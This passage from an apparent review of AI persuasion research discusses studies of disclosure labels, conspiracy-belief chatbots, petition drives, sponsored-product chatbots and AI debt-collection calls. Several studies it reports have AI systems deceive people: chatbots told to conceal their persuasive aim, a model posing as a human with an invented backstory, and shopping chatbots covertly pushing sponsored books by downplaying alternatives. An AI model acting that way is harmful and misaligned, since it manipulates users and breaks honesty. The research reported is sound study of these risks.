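People told that the persuader was an AI moved 1.04 points less than people told it was human, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.89 points less, about 30% of the average change, to 0.80 points more. The experiment therefore rules out a collapse in persuasion but not a modest reduction. When the researchers left out people who doubted what they were told, the gap grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants moved about 3 points less when told the persuader was an AI than when told it was human.

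A law requiring AI labels would mostly add them to messages that now state no author, so the unlabelled group is the better comparison for judging its effects. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points further than that group, a difference well within what chance could produce. In the unlabelled group, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

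### Lower ratings but similar persuasion

Earlier studies had suggested that labels would matter more. *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (Lim and Schmälzle, 2023) describes one in which Karinshak and co-workers used GPT-3 to write messages promoting vaccination. When the messages had no labels, people rated GPT-3's as more effective than those from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. When GPT-3's messages had an AI label, people rated them below messages with the agency's label or no label.

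In Lim and Schmälzle's own experiment, 142 young adults judged 15 AI-generated messages against vaping and 15 tweets by people. Labels identifying the source lowered the AI messages' average rating from 4.31 to 4.23 on a five-point scale and raised the tweets' average from 4.18 to 4.21. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the narrowing of the gap between the two ratings was. The AI messages still scored slightly higher, and the labels made no significant difference when people ranked all 30 messages.

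*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study by Ji and Zhang of messages correcting health misinformation. People found the AI's messages stronger than human ones in emotional appeal (pathos) and argument (logos), but found their source less credible (ethos). An AI label made the messages less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this effect.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because many of the earlier studies asked people what they thought of a message, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured people's opinions before and after they read one. People can think poorly of a message and still be persuaded by it. The results may also differ because Lim and Schmälzle's participants saw AI and human labels side by side, which invites a preference between them, while each of Gallegos and colleagues' participants read a single message.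 When participants in *Label Over Logic* (2026) ranked types of source directly, they put human comments above AI ones and comments with no stated source last.

Different measures cannot be the whole explanation, because Gallegos and colleagues also asked people how accurate the message was and whether they would share it, and found no effect of the labels on either answer. Their label described an "expert" AI model, which may have offset some distrust. Their messages also relied on evidence and endorsements from experts. An AI label might make a vivid personal story less persuasive, because readers would know that nobody had lived through it.

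A meta-analysis by Huang and Wang covered 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns* summarises it as finding that AI and human communicators were equally effective at changing attitudes and behaviour, but that AI was less effective at changing what people said they intended to do. Many of those experiments predate today's language models, but the results are another reason not to substitute one measure of a message's success for another.

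### Disclosing the source and disclosing the aim

A label can only have an effect if it gives people new information. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card labeling the content as AI-generated, then a banner throughout the chat. A third saw the same card and banner and also read the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

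| Disclosure | Average change in attitude, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference. But in all three groups, 98% to 99% of people said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. The result is good evidence that labelling a chatbot does little, but weaker evidence that people treat a chatbot as they would a person, since hardly anyone believed they had talked to a person. Many people in Hackenburg and colleagues' contests may also have guessed when their partner was an AI, although nobody told them.

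Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions halved the change in attitude. People who read them argued against the chatbot more in their minds, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder. They also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. They still wrote slightly more messages than the group with no disclosure. However, everyone had to complete at least two rounds, so the experiment could not show whether the warning would stop people from starting a chat.

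This loss of influence may have little to do with AI. People might react the same way to a human canvasser who showed them a script with the instruction "do not reveal that you are trying to persuade them". The disclosure revealed the aim, the method and the instruction to hide the aim, and that instruction may have caused much of the loss.

### Conspiracy theories and the supposed human

To find out whether people respond differently to a machine, researchers have to make some participants believe they are talking to a person. Several have done this with conversations about conspiracy theories, building on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In that experiment, 2,190 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence suited to what each had said. Belief fell by about 20%, so someone who started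 out 80% confident would typically end at about 64%.

One possible explanation was that people accept correction more easily from a machine, which has no political side and will not think them foolish. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people who held either a conspiracy belief or another belief that most experts reject. All of them talked to GPT-4o, but the researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, and the label made no significant difference to either.

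The label "expert" only implies a human, and not everyone read it that way. In their comments afterwards, 45% of the people in that group clearly referred to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. The expert group also had a higher dropout rate, 47.5% compared with 42.7%, but the result held when the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had kept their original belief.

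*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reached a different result with 554 people who distrusted the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Claude Sonnet 4 argued with them over three rounds. In the human-label group, it posed as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, with a backstory, delayed replies and occasional spelling mistakes. The study also ran only during office hours.

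Compared with a control conversation, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points when people thought they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 when they thought they were talking to a person. Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to reduce confidence more, but people saw the supposed AI as less neutral and a greater threat to their freedom to decide for themselves.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers excluded 87 people, about a third of the human-label group, who doubted that their partner was human. People in the AI-label group who would have been equally suspicious stayed in, since they were told the truth. If the 87 did not change their minds at all, including them would cut the human label's lead from 5.9 points to about 1.7. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but they may still have been harder to persuade.

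If the gap is real, the perceived neutrality of the source could explain it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested a related idea by making a model seem politically biased to some participants. Those participants rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive than the others did and were less willing to have such a conversation again. An AI can evidently lose influence because of a bad reputation, like *Pravda* in Hovland and Weiss's experiment, as well as because it is a machine.

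### Arguing with something that cannot change its mind

People may also behave differently in a conversation with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on everyday matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were chatting with an AI and others believed they were chatting with another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. People who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

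In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Some said that AI cannot really hold an opinion, and others said that its position is fixed in advance. According to Tomaino, people defend their views partly in the hope of changing the other person's mind. If they see no chance of that, they defend their views less and leave the opposing argument unanswered.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results support part of this account, because people who learned of the chatbot's aim argued against it more and changed their views less. The conspiracy experiments offer less support. Ballot and colleagues found no clear difference between labels in how much people argued against their partner. In Boissin and colleagues' experiment, people used a narrower vocabulary with the supposed AI but did not use significantly fewer of the connecting words that hold arguments together.

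| Experiment | Subject | Effect of an AI label compared with a human or expert label |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Little-discussed policies | No significant difference |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other unsupported beliefs | No significant difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Less persuasion |
| Tomaino | Everyday opinions | More persuasion |

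The importance of the subject might explain some of these differences. Someone who has refused a vaccine has more reason to ask who built the AI and why than someone who prefers morning exercise. Ballot and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but add that people may have grown more suspicious of AI since Boissin and colleagues' study. The four experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

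### Customers who can hang up

The largest penalty for disclosure comes from a field experiment in China. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a call offering a loan renewal, either from a human worker or from a voice chatbot. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot said at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

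A drop of that size could occur because fewer customers stay on the line, because fewer of those who stay are persuaded, or both. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 customers stay and 10% of those buy, making 80 sales. Sales would fall to 16 if only 160 stayed and 10% of them bought, or if all 800 stayed and only 2% bought. A survey experiment that pays people to finish the conversation would find no effect in the first case and a very large one in the second.

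Customers in the experiment could hang up, and disclosure made the calls much shorter. But Luo and colleagues report that disclosure still reduced purchases after they accounted for hang-ups, so people who left at once were not the only cause. Customers were curt with the disclosed chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as capable as the undisclosed one. Some customers learned they had spoken to a chatbot only after the conversation or after buying. This later disclosure did less harm, as INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019) also indicates.

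These calls took place at least three years before ChatGPT appeared, and the chatbot followed a highly structured script. Customers in 2019 had good reason to expect a machine to misunderstand any unusual question. The penalty was smaller among customers with experience of AI, and far more people have that experience now.

A later field experiment found a much smaller loss from disclosure. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied automated calls offering freight orders to 11,000 Chinese truck drivers. Telling drivers at the start that the caller was a chatbot reduced the probability of a response by about 11%. Adding interjections and filler words to the chatbot's speech raised that probability by more than 5.6%, and still helped when the chatbot disclosed its identity. Drivers may have been more willing to listen because the call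 offered them work instead of a loan.

Who starts the conversation probably matters as well. In Tannenbaum's website trial, Javo did about as well as human staff even though it told customers it was an AI. Those customers had visited the website and opened the chat themselves, whereas the customers in Luo and colleagues' study had to decide within seconds whether to listen to an unexpected caller.

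Even when money is at stake, disclosure does not always reduce trust. In *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray had people play a game in which they could earn more by trusting an automated partner, but could end up with nothing if the partner took the money. Telling players that the partner was automated had no detectable effect on how many took the risk. The researchers suspect that many had already guessed it was, which would make this another case where disclosure gave people little new information.

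### How people judge AI political outreach

A campaign's method can hurt it even when it changes a voter's mind. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to name an issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk to them. The researchers varied whether the person would talk to a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the campaign meant to inform or to persuade.

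| Effect of describing an AI instead of a human, on a 7-point scale | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Threat to freedom of opinion | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

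People thought worse of AI outreach on every measure except their own willingness to take part. An openly persuasive aim made people feel their freedom was under threat much more than the use of AI did, by 0.87 points in the US and 0.79 in the UK. But the use of AI hurt their view of the organisation slightly more. People apparently object to a campaign's use of AI for reasons other than fear of manipulation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that using AI breaks an expectation that political contact should come from someone who can answer for it.

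Willingness to take part is the closest of these measures to engagement, and it did not fall, which is encouraging for campaigns. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the AI, perhaps because a chatbot will not judge them. But agreeing to an imagined conversation takes no effort, and few people may want to talk to a political chatbot unless they are paid. The same participants said they would be more likely to avoid campaigns that contacted them in this way, so any harm to engagement may appear only when a campaign next contacts them.

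### Arguments, trust and care

An argument can be just as persuasive when an AI wrote it. A claim that a city's trams carry 40,000 people a day supports the same conclusion whoever makes it, and a reader who doubts the figure can look it up. In their work on conspiracy theories, Boissin and colleagues conclude that the AI succeeded because it could assemble the relevant facts, and they expect that a human who could do the same would persuade just as well.

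An AI label on a picture removes the main reason to believe the claim it implies, because a photograph is evidence only if a camera recorded something that happened, whereas a label on a sound argument leaves the reasons in place. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims they implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

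People can rarely check much during a conversation, which may be why the source mattered to participants in Ballot and colleagues' study. An AI label therefore affects an argument's persuasiveness least when people can test the argument against what they already know, or when little depends on whether it is true.

Comfort depends more on its source. Boissin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak whose title gives the main finding: *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. The model had learned what to say, since its words could make people feel heard. But part of the value of a kind reply is that someone chose to spend time on it.

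Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people a story of about 200 words that was labeled as written by a human, labeled as written by an AI, or given no author label. The labels had no reliable effect on how much people enjoyed the story or how creative they found it. But people who saw the human label estimated that it had taken about two and a half hours to write, far longer than people who saw the AI label estimated. This perceived effort may matter more in a condolence letter than in a story, since the recipient might feel let down to learn that a friend had spent ten seconds generating the letter.

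Persuasion that relies on a sense of obligation may weaken most when people know the persuader is an AI. Customers who promise a person to pay by Friday may keep their word because they would be embarrassed to let that person down. They may feel no such embarrassment towards a machine, however well worded its messages are. Companies that use AI to collect debts can test this by counting how many promises customers keep.

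## Getting people to sign, buy and repay

Most experiments on AI persuasion have measured attitudes, or how people judge something, which a survey can record in seconds. Behaviour is what people do about it, and usually requires them to give up time, money or privacy. A voter can come to support a cause and never do anything for it, and a borrower can repay a loan while still thinking the interest unfair. Whether people act also depends on whether they get round to it, and sometimes on whether they feel they owe it to someone.

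### Signing a petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each person rated their support for a real petition, such as one to protect trees or to match seats in parliament to votes, and for the organisation behind it. A computer then assigned them either to a typed conversation with an AI that tried to get them to sign without revealing that aim, or to a control conversation on a neutral subject such as recycling. The conversations lasted about seven minutes.

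To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and submit the form. Saying yes afterwards was not enough, and they could give up at any point.

In the first experiment, in September 2025, the AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. People also gave the organisation 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. The AI raised the share who left the money they had raised with the organisation, rather than sending it to an independent charity evaluator, by 11.3 points. People could raise extra money by clicking a button up to 100 times. The AI added 2.3 clicks, but this increase was not significant without the petition on child poverty. In the second experiment, in March 2026, the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 points.

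Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier trials and found these effects similar to, and often larger than, those of other methods, including face-to-face canvassing. But the participants were paid for the conversation, and signing a petition is a small favour. The experiments included no human persuaders, so they cannot show whether a person would have collected more signatures.

### Convincing people and mobilising them

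Among the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the ones that raised support for the petitions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment it was 0.18, and neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

These correlations compare versions of the AI, not people, so a person's opinions could still be related to their actions. The correlations are also imprecise because there were only eight strategies. A correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8. Signing also varied little between strategies, so there was little to explain.

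Comparing the strategies directly is more informative. Four of the eight produced these results:

| What the AI's instructions told it to do | Increase in signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Use any mixture of the other seven strategies | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Lead the person through small commitments to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Give facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 |

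Facts about the issue were among the best ways to raise support for a petition, but they produced the fewest signatures. In the first experiment, facts raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but signing rose by about the same amount (12 points with facts and 13 with other instructions). Support, but not signing, rose most in the combinations where people said they had learned most.

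One likely reason is that attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who did. Facts can bring an opponent closer to agreeing without making them willing to sign. A supporter already agrees and may only need to be asked, or to get help turning a vague intention into a plan. Political scientists call this kind of prompting mobilisation and distinguish it from persuasion.

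Suppose 60 out of 100 people are unconvinced and 40 already agree. A conversation full of facts raises each unconvinced person's support by 10 points on a 100-point scale, but none of them signs, while 10 of the supporters do. A conversation about how to sign changes nobody's opinion but gets 16 supporters to sign. The first conversation raises average support by 6 points more than the second but produces 6 fewer signatures.

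Facts were weaker at producing action than the other strategies, but still had about four-fifths of their average effect. They fell behind only in the second experiment. The researchers applied this finding to the Save the Children appeal in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

The AI got the most signatures when it could choose its own methods. In the earlier study of 19 models, models given that freedom were less persuasive than models told to use facts. A developer who tested only for changes in opinion would therefore have picked the wrong instructions for a petition drive.

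### Steering a shopper's choice

A petitioner has to get people to do something they had not planned to do. Shoppers already intend to choose a product, so a seller may only have to change which one. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks. Each person used either a search engine or a chatbot to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495.

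Software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better than the rest. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
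| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Promoting chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The researchers asked shoppers whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. A shopper's detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero if the shopper had noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of people who used the openly promoting chatbot noticed a bias, but about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

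The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. The low detection score in that group is odd, since the labels showed which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the advice. Some may also have thought that openly labelled promotion was not bias.

The chatbot praised almost every sponsored book and often tied it to the shopper's tastes. It also undersold the alternatives by adding caveats and describing them in fewer words. Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot used these tactics more. The researchers did not vary the tactics at random, so they cannot be sure that the tactics caused the choices. But a chatbot needs no charm or standing to leave information out, and a shopper who relies on it to compare books can easily miss the omission.

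Shoppers had little reason to resist, since they were not spending their own money and many of the books may have suited them about equally well. When the researchers offered them $1 instead of the book, between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction, but the same result would occur if people were nearly indifferent between the books.

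The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people reconsider. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a promoting chatbot and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. The experiment had no human seller. The live trial of the sales agent Javo did, and its customers spent their own money.

### Calls to borrowers who are behind

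A borrower who has missed a payment will probably be harder to persuade than someone choosing a free book. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied debt-collection calls at a Chinese online lender between 2021 and 2023. Some borrowers heard from human callers and others from software. The software sorted borrowers' answers into seven types, replied from scripts, and spoke in a voice that people could easily recognise as synthetic. Both kinds of caller warned of consequences such as a damaged credit record and tried to get a promise to pay.

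The lender ran a randomized experiment on borrowers who had fallen behind for a second time and still owed more than 300 yuan (about $42). Humans made all the calls to one group, starting two days after the due date. AI callers contacted the other group on days 2 to 5, and humans took over on day 6.

Choi and colleagues measured how much of the overdue amount each group had repaid. They discounted later payments at 24% a year, because the lender could have lent the money out in the meantime. A payment of 100 yuan made 30 days later would count as about 98.

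A company rule allowed a second comparison. AI callers almost always kept the case permanently if a borrower owed 300 yuan or less, but humans took over by day 6 if the borrower owed slightly more. People who owe 299 yuan should resemble people who owe 301, so a jump in repayment at the limit probably comes from the change of caller. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity.

| Days after the due date | AI for four days, then humans, compared with humans throughout | AI throughout, compared with humans by day 6 |
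|---|---|---|
| 2 | −9 | −4 |
| 30 | −0.8 | −9 |
| 360 | −0.7 | about −5 |

The figures are percentage points of the amount overdue. In the randomized experiment, the gap widened to 12 points by day 5, when the AI had collected 24% less than the human callers, and shrank to 2 points by day 10, after humans had taken over. The early gap for small debts is harder to interpret, because AI also called most of the borrowers just above the limit during the first few days.

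For borrowers with good credit scores, the AI callers eventually came within about 2 points of human callers. The long-run gap was largest for borrowers with poor scores. Someone who has the money but forgot to pay may need only a reminder, which a machine can give, while someone short of money has to be persuaded to pay this debt before other bills.

AI calls cost the lender almost nothing, but on larger debts the wages saved did not fully make up for the money the AI failed to collect. On small debts, the difference between AI and human callers in the amount collected, net of wages, was no longer statistically significant after about eight months.

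#### Damage that lasted

The human callers never quite recovered what the AI had failed to collect, even after almost a year of further calls. Borrowers whom AI called first were also more likely to miss later payments. Among those always called by humans, 60% missed the next payment, and the rate was 2.3 percentage points higher among those first called by AI. A year later the difference was still 1.3 points.

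Any weak first call might do similar damage, so Choi and colleagues looked at two less effective kinds of human call. Borrowers first called on a weekend repaid 1.5 points less on the first day, and those first assigned to an inexperienced caller repaid 1.1 points less. Both gaps disappeared within days, which suggests that contact from a machine did lasting harm that an ordinary poor call does not. But these human callers were still far more effective than the AI, so a human as ineffective as the AI might have done the same harm.

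### Why borrowers paid people more

Human callers had some advantages unrelated to how they talked. They called each borrower 29% more often on day 2, and the longer interval between the AI's calls explains roughly 1.7 points of that day's 8.8-point gap. At first they also called more of the borrowers' emergency contacts, typically parents and colleagues. From April 2022 the company banned both humans and the AI from calling these contacts before day 5. Through day 4, the AI collected 13.3 points less than humans before the ban and 9.4 points less after it, so pressure through family and colleagues explains part of the human advantage but not most of it.

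#### Voice quality

Borrowers hung up within the first ten seconds about equally often on AI and human callers, so the synthetic voice did not make people hang up at once. In the loan-renewal trial, by contrast, customers cut calls short when a chatbot disclosed what it was. The voice may still have made the rest of the call less persuasive. Every AI caller had a synthetic voice, and borrowers could tell from it that they were talking to a machine, so the experiment cannot show whether they disliked the sound or reacted to the caller's identity.

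#### Skill in bargaining

The software negotiated poorly. It usually asked for payment within two hours and could extend the deadline to the end of the day, but never later. If a borrower complained or shouted, it switched to closing remarks. Human callers had conversation templates but could depart from them. In the first call each borrower answered, human calls lasted 31 seconds longer than the AI's, after adjusting for the time of day. Human calls also varied more in length, perhaps because the callers adapted to what they heard.

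The company upgraded the AI five times and, during each changeover, randomly assigned borrowers to the old or new version. Repayment over the first five days rose by 3 points from the first version to the fourth. The company had mainly improved how the AI recognised and understood speech, so better understanding helped. But a large gap remained, and these upgrades cannot show what a caller free to improvise would achieve.

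#### Promises to a machine

In the first call they answered, about 44% of borrowers promised the AI that they would pay. With human callers, the share was 21 percentage points higher. Borrowers who promised a human were also 20 points more likely to have paid by the end of that day than those who promised the AI. The AI recorded only promises to pay the same day, while humans also recorded promises to pay the next day, so this difference should have lowered the same-day payment rate for humans.

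Borrowers who promised a human that they would pay were 25 percentage points more likely to pay that day than those who spoke to a human and made no promise. For the AI, the difference was 13 percentage points. This fits the idea that a promise to a machine feels less binding, but borrowers chose whether to promise, so those who promised the AI may have differed from those who promised a human. But if the AI had obtained promises only from people who were about to pay anyway, those people should have been more reliable than the ones who promised a human.

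Two other things could make promises to the AI look weaker. A research assistant read 100 calls that the software recorded as promises and found a promise in only 84. If the wrongly recorded borrowers paid as often as those who made no promise, this error would account for about 3 of the 20 points. The AI also waited longer before following up a promise on the same day, about three and a half hours compared with about an hour and a half for a typical human caller. Among the human callers, though, slower follow-up had no clear effect on repayment.

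Research on other tasks supports the idea that people feel less obligation to a machine. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies in which people dealt with either a person or a machine that performed equally well. People were less generous and helpful towards machines, by 0.65 standard deviations, and showed less moral concern, including guilt, by 0.38 standard deviations. They were about as willing to rely on a machine as on a person. The first two averages come from only nine and eight studies, but the pattern could explain why an AI can change beliefs easily and still have trouble collecting a debt. People may need more than trust to keep an inconvenient promise.

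Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026), in *AI in Debt Collection*, found a similar pattern among 3,514 people in eleven European countries. People considered human contact about a debt fairer than AI contact and more likely to make them reciprocate, but trusted the two equally. Human contact also made them feel more stigma, which may be part of why human contact works, since people who feel ashamed in front of a caller may pay to end the feeling.

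The weaker obligation may depend on how the machine behaves. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) calls people's tendency to cooperate less with machines the "machine penalty". In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 people played games where players could make promises before deciding whether to cooperate. Language models with selfish or unconditionally cooperative personas got less cooperation than people did, but models with a fair persona got about as much. This result may not carry over to debts, because a borrower has less to gain from cooperating than a player in such a game.

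The debt experiment shows that replacing human callers with this software reduced repayment. It does not show how much of the drop came from the voice, the scripts or a weaker sense of obligation, because all three changed together. In a better test, human callers would read out a language model's replies to some borrowers, while the same model would call others itself in a natural voice and say that it was an AI. Both groups would then face the same bargaining skill. If the borrowers called by humans still kept more of their promises, the most likely reason would be that people feel more obliged to a person than to an AI.

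### Newer voice agents

Today's voice agents can converse much more freely than that software, but *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models concede more than human negotiators do. A collector that concedes too easily might get more promises to pay but recover less money. *Everyone is unique* (2026) describes DebtGPT, a model trained to consider both the money recovered and the borrower's experience, but another language model, rather than borrowers, rated that experience.

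Law also limits how freely a collector can talk. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, built a Thai voice agent that can speak only approved sentences, and tested whether it followed the required procedure. For example, it must confirm that it has reached the borrower before mentioning the debt. Limiting the agent to approved sentences should prevent illegal threats, but it also brings back some of the rigidity of the older software.

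Companies have tried newer voice agents on other tasks. Kaewtawee and colleagues built a telesales agent using a model that takes in and produces sound directly, and it nearly matched people in scripted test calls. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) studied real job interviews and found that applicants interviewed by an AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. But job applicants want the conversation to succeed, and the interviewer mainly has to collect information. None of these studies measured whether a current voice model can get real borrowers to repay.

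A more natural voice might not close the gap, even if borrowers could no longer tell whether a human or a machine was calling. Choi and colleagues warn that people may then assume every caller is a machine, and human collectors could lose their current advantage.

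## Persuasion outside paid experiments

In experiments, chatbots have changed the opinions of strangers who were paid to talk to them. If they did so as easily in daily life, campaigns would have a powerful new tool, and some election or public debate would probably show its effects. Few signs of this have appeared. Chatbots may persuade less well outside experiments, or they may persuade well but seldom get people to listen. Some of their successes may also go unnoticed.

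### Looking for traces

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the experimental results have not carried over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had worked, a late swing would have made Republicans beat their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied.

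Foreign influence operations have done no better. OpenAI's first report on those using ChatGPT covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because no one else was replying. Tadepalli calls the paid experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and may not hold their opinions very strongly.

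*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a milder conclusion. Linch places AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional, such as a salesperson making sales. This rating covers a very broad range of abilities, including building relationships, deceiving people and founding new religions. Linch accepts that AI beat experts in typed conversations but gives more weight to AI's apparently small effect on the world.

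Election results are a poor test of Tadepalli's argument. An advertisement made with AI is still a one-way message, while the largest experimental effects came from conversations. The Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a half-point gain.

Successful covert persuasion would also leave few traces. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and campaigns have reasons to keep quiet about their methods. Marty Santalucia, whose firm sells AI texting, told NPR in *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that campaigns want to protect their "secret sauce" and are unsure how the public will react. But there would also be few traces if AI persuaded hardly anyone, so secrecy justifies doubt but isn't evidence of hidden success.

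Linch's ranking has a different weakness because it combines skill with opportunity. A canvasser is no less skilled when nobody opens the door, but getting people to open it is part of the job, so it is reasonable to count it. The bigger problem is that one ranking covers abilities that may differ enormously. An AI could beat champion debaters in a chat window and still be unable to keep a friend for ten years, and its overall rank would depend on how much each ability counted.

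### The price of a persuaded voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of both reaching and persuading voters. In two survey experiments with 10,417 participants, Claude models were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, the models and the videos each raised support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later.

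The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the share of people reached who change their minds and stay persuaded. Chen and colleagues compared unskippable YouTube advertisements with three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
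| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot advertised on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot on the survey panel Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbots look cheaper than the advertisements because the researchers discounted only the advertisements' effect. They asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's survey effect would survive in real life. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used 1% for the advertisements but assumed the chatbots would keep their whole effect.

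If the advertisements kept 14% of their initial effect, they would have a lasting effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbots also kept 14%, they would cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. The experts were judging advertisements, and people who choose to start a conversation may pay more attention than people waiting for a video to begin. Even so, the claim that chatbots are cheaper depends almost entirely on how much of the effect is assumed to last.

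Chen and colleagues concluded that traditional methods are easier to scale. They estimated that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes, even with the 1% assumption. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes.

Newer models have improved chatbots' results in this comparison. In their 2026 benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a campaign advertisement. A more persuasive chatbot lowers the cost per voter, but campaigns still have to get people to talk to it.

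### Seventy-three conversations

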